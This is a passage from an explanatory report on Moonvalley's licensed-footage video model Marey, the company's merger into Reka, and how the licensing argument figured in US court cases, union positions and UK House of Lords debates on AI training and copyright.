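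Marey may still exist under another name. Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation* describes a faster version of the company's "existing" video generator, available to selected users. Reka had previously concentrated on analysing video, so this generator could well be Marey or a descendant. But Reka doesn't identify the model or describe its training data.

It is also unclear what happened to the licences. If Reka took them over on the terms Talukdar had described, it could keep running the old model but might need new agreements to train another one on the same footage. Reka would also have to follow any limits in the contracts on what the footage could be used for. It lists autonomous defence among the applications of its models, and a student who licensed her spare B-roll to help filmmakers might object to that. There is no evidence that Reka has used Moonvalley's footage for defence.

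Reka's statement doesn't mention Asteria or Talukdar either. Y Combinator's *Moonvalley*, an undated page from one of the company's investors, still lists Talukdar and Thomas as active founders. It isn't clear what Talukdar did after the merger or who now owns Asteria.

### Why Moonvalley lost its independence

The Information's explanation, quoted by DigitalToday, was that AI models are expensive to develop, computing power is increasingly hard to get, and start-ups in niche markets such as video also face copyright issues.

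The first two problems have little to do with where the footage came from. Reka's account of its video generator gives some idea of the computing involved. The network has 30 billion weights, and the original version had to run more than 100 times to produce each segment of video. Reka's engineers made the process 11.8 times faster, but a company selling clips to subscribers in 2025 would have had to pay for something closer to the slow version, whether or not it had scraped its training data.

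The copyright explanation does not fit Moonvalley very well, since the company existed to avoid that problem. It could apply in another way, because Moonvalley had to pay for footage that its rivals took for free. But at the rates Adobe was offering, licence fees were probably a small part of Moonvalley's spending unless it bought far more than 10,000 hours of footage.

OpenAI's experience is the best reason not to blame the licensing. Sora used copyrighted footage that OpenAI hadn't cleared, according to The Ankler, and OpenAI had far more money than Moonvalley, but it still decided in March 2026 to close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the model needed much more processing power than text or images did, and that the Sora team would move to world models and robotics, which is more or less where Moonvalley's researchers went. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to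 business reality* (2026) noted that the closure also removed a source of copyright risk before OpenAI sold shares to the public. A takeover doesn't prove that licensed training doesn't work, any more than Sora's closure proves that scraping doesn't. The Curious Refuge review is better evidence of a technical weakness in Marey, although it can't separate the effect of the data from that of a smaller budget.

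The commercial claim holds up much less well. Asteria and Moonvalley had said that Marey would be the only model Hollywood could use. If studios had believed that, Moonvalley should have had the market to itself, and investors should have preferred it to Runway, which faced a lawsuit. Instead, Runway raised its $315 million a few months before Moonvalley's owners swapped their company for Reka shares. Reka's announcement doesn't mention licensed data, which is strange if Reka considered it a valuable part of what it was getting.

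Moonvalley's supporters could reply that the company was too early. The main benefit of licensed data to a customer is protection from lawsuits, which will look much more valuable if Disney or the YouTube creators win. This is a reasonable argument, but a start-up has to pay for its computing while the courts decide, whereas Adobe can afford to wait. That gives some support to OpenAI's warning that compulsory licensing would favour the largest firms, though nobody has shown that Moonvalley ran out of money or that licences were the expense it couldn't afford.

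## How artists, guilds and lawmakers in the US and UK used the example

Marey's admirers called it proof before the public could try it. But most of the people who cited it by name, apart from journalists, had a stake in Moonvalley or Asteria. The unions, officials and legislators who wanted AI companies to pay for their data mostly based their arguments on licensing in general rather than on Marey.

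### Advocates in Hollywood

Natasha Lyonne was the best-known advocate. At a conference in December 2025 she objected to companies that "rob freely under the auspices of acceleration or China", Fortune reported. She was referring to developers' common argument that American companies will fall behind Chinese ones if they have to license everything. Lyonne called having a licensed model "a pretty revolutionary act". But she said she hadn't yet used AI to make a film or series, so she was vouching for how Asteria and Moonvalley had built the model more than for what it could do. As Asteria's co-founder, she stood to gain if Hollywood agreed with her.

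In March 2025, days after Moonvalley announced Marey, she and more than 400 other people in entertainment had signed an open letter to the White House making the broader argument. The administration was collecting ideas for an AI plan, and OpenAI and Google had asked it to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted work. The signatories replied that AI companies could negotiate licences, as other industries do. The letter didn't name Moonvalley.

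Ed Ulbrich, a visual effects producer who worked on *Titanic* and *Top Gun: Maverick*, is a more interesting witness because he had been negative about generative AI. Moonvalley hired him in June 2025 to deal with the studios. Futurism quotes him as saying that the "clean model" was the "game-changer" for him: "No stolen pixels, no scraping of the internet." By then, it was his job to persuade studios of this. A month before Marey's public launch, Moonvalley said in its press release about his appointment, carried by Business Wire, that the model "proves that powerful generative AI can be built without exploiting creators' work".

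Talukdar gave a less idealistic reason for studios to want Marey. He told Tech Brew that nearly all of them already used AI to plan shots, but their lawyers "just can't sign off" on it for production. Licensing the training data addresses the lawyers' concern whether or not the artists agreed to the licence.

### Objections that a licence doesn't answer

A photographer who loses a commission to an AI-generated picture is no better off if the developer paid for the model's training data. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 58% of photographers said they had already lost work to generative AI. It also cites a forecast, commissioned by an international confederation of authors' societies, that AI could put 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028. In the forecast, the losses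 come from both unlicensed copying and substitution, where customers buy the AI version instead. Licensed models remove the first cause but could make the second worse, because studios that had avoided AI on legal advice could start using them.

Even the filmmakers who praised Marey talked a lot about cutting costs, and much of the saving would presumably come from wages. Ulbrich answers that people had the same fears about computer-generated effects, which went on to create hundreds of thousands of jobs. He may be right about the total, but the new jobs didn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones.

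Lyonne faced this objection herself in April 2025, when Asteria announced that she would direct the film *Uncanny Valley* with the help of AI. Asteria stressed that the model was clean, but many people online still attacked her.

Imitation is another problem, because copyright protects a particular work but not usually a general style. A user of a licensed model may therefore be free to ask for something that looks like a living director's films. Customers could also give Marey a still image or an existing video as a starting point. Moonvalley's licences covered the footage it trained on, so it couldn't tell from them whether a customer had permission to upload someone else's work.

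DACS, a British society that manages artists' copyrights, surveyed 1,000 artists. Its representative, Reema Selhi, said in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that 84% would license their work for AI training if they were paid. Many were also very concerned about developers using it without permission. Some of the 84% may have decided that they would rather be paid if developers are going to use their work anyway. Even so, the result suggests that consent and payment would satisfy many visual artists.

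### What the unions have said

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, is not known to have made a statement on Moonvalley. It is also not established that the Writers Guild, the Directors Guild, the Animation Guild or IATSE, which represents film crews, took a position on the company. The unions want consent and payment, but that isn't an endorsement of a particular product.

SAG-AFTRA endorses some AI companies by name. It has recognised Ethovox, which voice actors own and manage, for agreeing to the union's rules while building a voice model. The rules guarantee performers informed consent, payment and control over the use of their voice, likeness and performance. Moonvalley, by contrast, described buying footage from its owners, who may not be the people in it.

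The union also objects to some uses of AI regardless of how the developer trained it. In September 2025 it criticised Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) quotes the union as saying it is "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics". The union also complained of "stolen performances". A fully licensed model could avoid that complaint, but an actor it replaced would still be out of work.

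A few weeks later, SAG-AFTRA, the big talent agencies and OpenAI announced their support for the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas of real people, according to MPR News (2025). OpenAI could support the bill while still defending unlicensed training, because permission to copy someone's face is separate from permission to train on a film. Meanwhile, the major studios were complaining that videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 infringed their copyrights.

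A newer group, the Creators Coalition on AI, says it doesn't oppose AI outright. According to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026), it wants transparency, consent and compensation for data. It also wants job protection, safeguards against deepfakes and a continued place for human authorship, so a company could meet its demands on data without meeting the one on jobs.

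### Whether a licence market counts against scraping

In an American court, Marey would be most directly useful under the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the work. A copyright owner could cite it to help show that she had lost a licence fee, though the developer she was suing could still call that argument circular.

American courts have been dealing with this circular reasoning for decades. In 1994 an appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The judges counted lost licence fees, but only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The market for photocopying qualified because publishers already had a clearing house that sold permission. The dissenting judge thought the reasoning was still circular, because companies paid the clearing house partly out of fear that courts would require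 it.

The US Copyright Office took a similar approach to AI in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It said the fourth factor will weigh against developers who don't get licences when they can, but may favour them where licensing is impossible in practice, because there may be no market to harm. The Office also rejected the comparison between training and human learning, because people keep imperfect impressions of what they read or watch, while training starts with perfect copies. Its reasoning concerned licensing markets generally and didn't depend on Moonvalley, whose model was still closed to the public. The report doesn't bind the courts, and President Trump dismissed the head of the Office a day after it came out.

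Judges have disagreed about whether lost licensing fees count as harm. In February 2025 the trial judge in the Westlaw case counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross Intelligence, and the appeals court has since upheld the ruling. Two California judges rejected the lost fees argument in June 2025. William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, held that copyright law didn't entitle authors to a market in licences for training. Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, found the argument circular. He was much more interested in whether AI-generated books would flood the market and reduce sales of human ones, but the authors suing Meta hadn't produced the evidence. Meta won, and Anthropic won on training but not on the pirated books it had kept.

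Marey matters less if Chhabria's theory prevails, because a film-maker would have to show that a model's output was displacing her work, which she could try to do whether or not anybody sold licences. Under the Copyright Office's approach, Marey would be quite useful to her lawyers as evidence that a start-up could buy enough footage to train a video model.

Its value would still depend on what Moonvalley was paying for. Selhi distinguishes content deals, which give a developer access to files it couldn't otherwise get, from copyright licences, which give it permission to copy. Nobody can scrape spare B-roll on a film student's hard drive, so a developer would have to pay for it even if all training were fair use. Roxanne Carter of Google made much the same distinction to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She saw a market developing for archives and specialised datasets,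 but didn't think Google should license what was freely available on the web.

Moonvalley's purchases therefore support the fourth-factor argument most strongly where the footage was already online and the company paid anyway, though how much was online isn't public. Even for that footage, Moonvalley may have paid because its customers' lawyers were worried about lawsuits, which is the Texaco dissenter's point. The circularity objection doesn't defeat the argument completely, since people were buying and selling before the courts had decided anything. But it does mean prices partly reflect guesses about how the courts will rule.

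Selhi's experience shows that the argument can also be circular in the other direction. DACS has a small bank of about 200,000 images, some of them found nowhere else, and no AI company would pay for it. She thought the companies expected to get similar images for free. If a court treated the lack of buyers as proof that no market exists, it would reward developers for not paying.

When Trump launched his AI plan in July 2025, he said developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. That makes his position fairly clear, but it doesn't change the Copyright Act, and the court cases over AI training have continued.

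### British campaigners and the Lords

In Britain the licensing campaign was better organised, and Moonvalley was even less visible in it. The main group is the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, whose *written evidence (AIC0001)* says that its more than 70 members include AI businesses but doesn't name them. Moonvalley's membership isn't confirmed. If it did belong, the Coalition would share its interests, so the Coalition's support wouldn't be independent evidence for Marey.

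The Coalition's biggest parliamentary success came in May 2025, when the Lords voted by 272 to 125 to make AI developers more open about the copyrighted works they train on. Baroness Kidron, who proposed the amendment, thanked the Coalition in her speech. In a statement published in AOP's *Government Must Accept Lords Transparency Amendment To The Data Bill* (2025), the Coalition argued that transparency would let copyright owners enforce their rights and help a licensing market grow. The statement did not mention Moonvalley or any other licensed model. A group of AI founders, investors and academics called the proposals a serious threat to Britain's AI ambitions. The government resisted, and the bill became law without the transparency duty, though ministers had to publish a report on the subject.

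In its evidence of December 2025, the Coalition urged the government to rule out a new text and data mining exception. It argued that this would give owners more bargaining power and lead developers to make deals. Here too it cited the licensing market in general and didn't name Moonvalley. It also said it was increasingly clear that unlicensed training wasn't fair use, and listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, at $3,000 or more per title, among the cases owners were winning. The settlement was weaker evidence than the Coalition suggested, because it was over pirated copies and the judge had already found that the training itself was fair use.

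Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the certifier Fairly Trained, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there was "no technical limitation to licensing". At Stability AI, he had licensed 800,000 songs in return for a share of revenue. He said the number of companies that license all their data was "vanishingly small", and that he knew of investors who had turned such companies away because their rivals didn't pay for data. Moonvalley did find investors, but he didn't mention it when asked who was buying licences.

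Technology trade groups replied a week later, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) for 9 December. Matthew Sinclair, of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that models learn from billions of web pages and that striking a deal with every owner was impossible. Vinous Ali, of the Startup Coalition, said that British start-ups couldn't afford the deals that large developers were making. The committee's chair pointed out that a witness on the next panel was training on licensed data, though this example wasn't Moonvalley.

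Marey is not much of a counterexample to Sinclair's argument, which was about models trained on more or less the whole internet. It is a better counterexample to Ali's, since Moonvalley was a start-up and did pay, though it had $154 million behind it. Antony Walker of techUK raised a case that may be harder for licensing. He said blurry photographs help teach a vehicle to recognise its surroundings, but are worth nothing to anyone else and would be difficult to license. Moonvalley was buying footage for film-makers, which is nearly the opposite kind of material.

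### "Licensing-first", and the government's answer

The Lords committee sided firmly with the copyright owners in March 2026. It wanted a "licensing-first" approach, in which commercial developers would need permission to train, and a legal duty for them to disclose their data. It also wanted ministers to rule out the opt-out exception. The evidence included a count of 120 known deals worldwide between AI developers and rights holders. But most of these seem to have been for refining existing models or looking up current information, while the claim about Marey concerned training a model from scratch.

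Neither the report's chapter on licensing nor its conclusions mention Moonvalley. The committee cited two language models, Apertus from Switzerland and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, as proof that developers can build competitive models openly. The training data for both is public. But both were trained partly on pages collected in bulk from the web, and the committee accepted that these probably included many copyrighted works. They are therefore good examples of transparency but not of licensing, while the opposite is true of Marey. The committee was asking for transparency and licensing together, and it had no model that clearly offered both.

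The committee recognised that a licence might not help the people who make films. Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society, which collect payments for directors and performers, said that their members often have to sign over all their rights to the producer. They asked for a right, which nobody could sign away, to fair payment from AI developers. The committee suggested that the government explore this. Under such a rule, a company like Moonvalley might owe the director money even after paying the production company that owned the film. That would improve on an ordinary licence, although paying directors afterwards is not the same as getting their consent.

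The government replied to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on 15 May. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the government said developers must get licences unless an existing exception applies, but didn't rule out a broader exception. It also promised a working group for smaller creators and a summer consultation on digital replicas. The firm's summary doesn't mention Moonvalley or any other licensed model. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, was pleased that ministers no longer preferred the opt-out, according to the committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

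Little had happened by the autumn. Edward Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, *Protect creators' rights*, gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August that it was still considering whether such a duty would work. In October, Caroline Dinenage asked in a letter published by the House of Commons which minister was responsible for AI and copyright, and when the summer consultation would start.

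The Coalition and the Lords committee had told ministers to copy Australia, which had rejected an exception for AI training in October 2025. A year later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked Australian plan for an opt-out exception.
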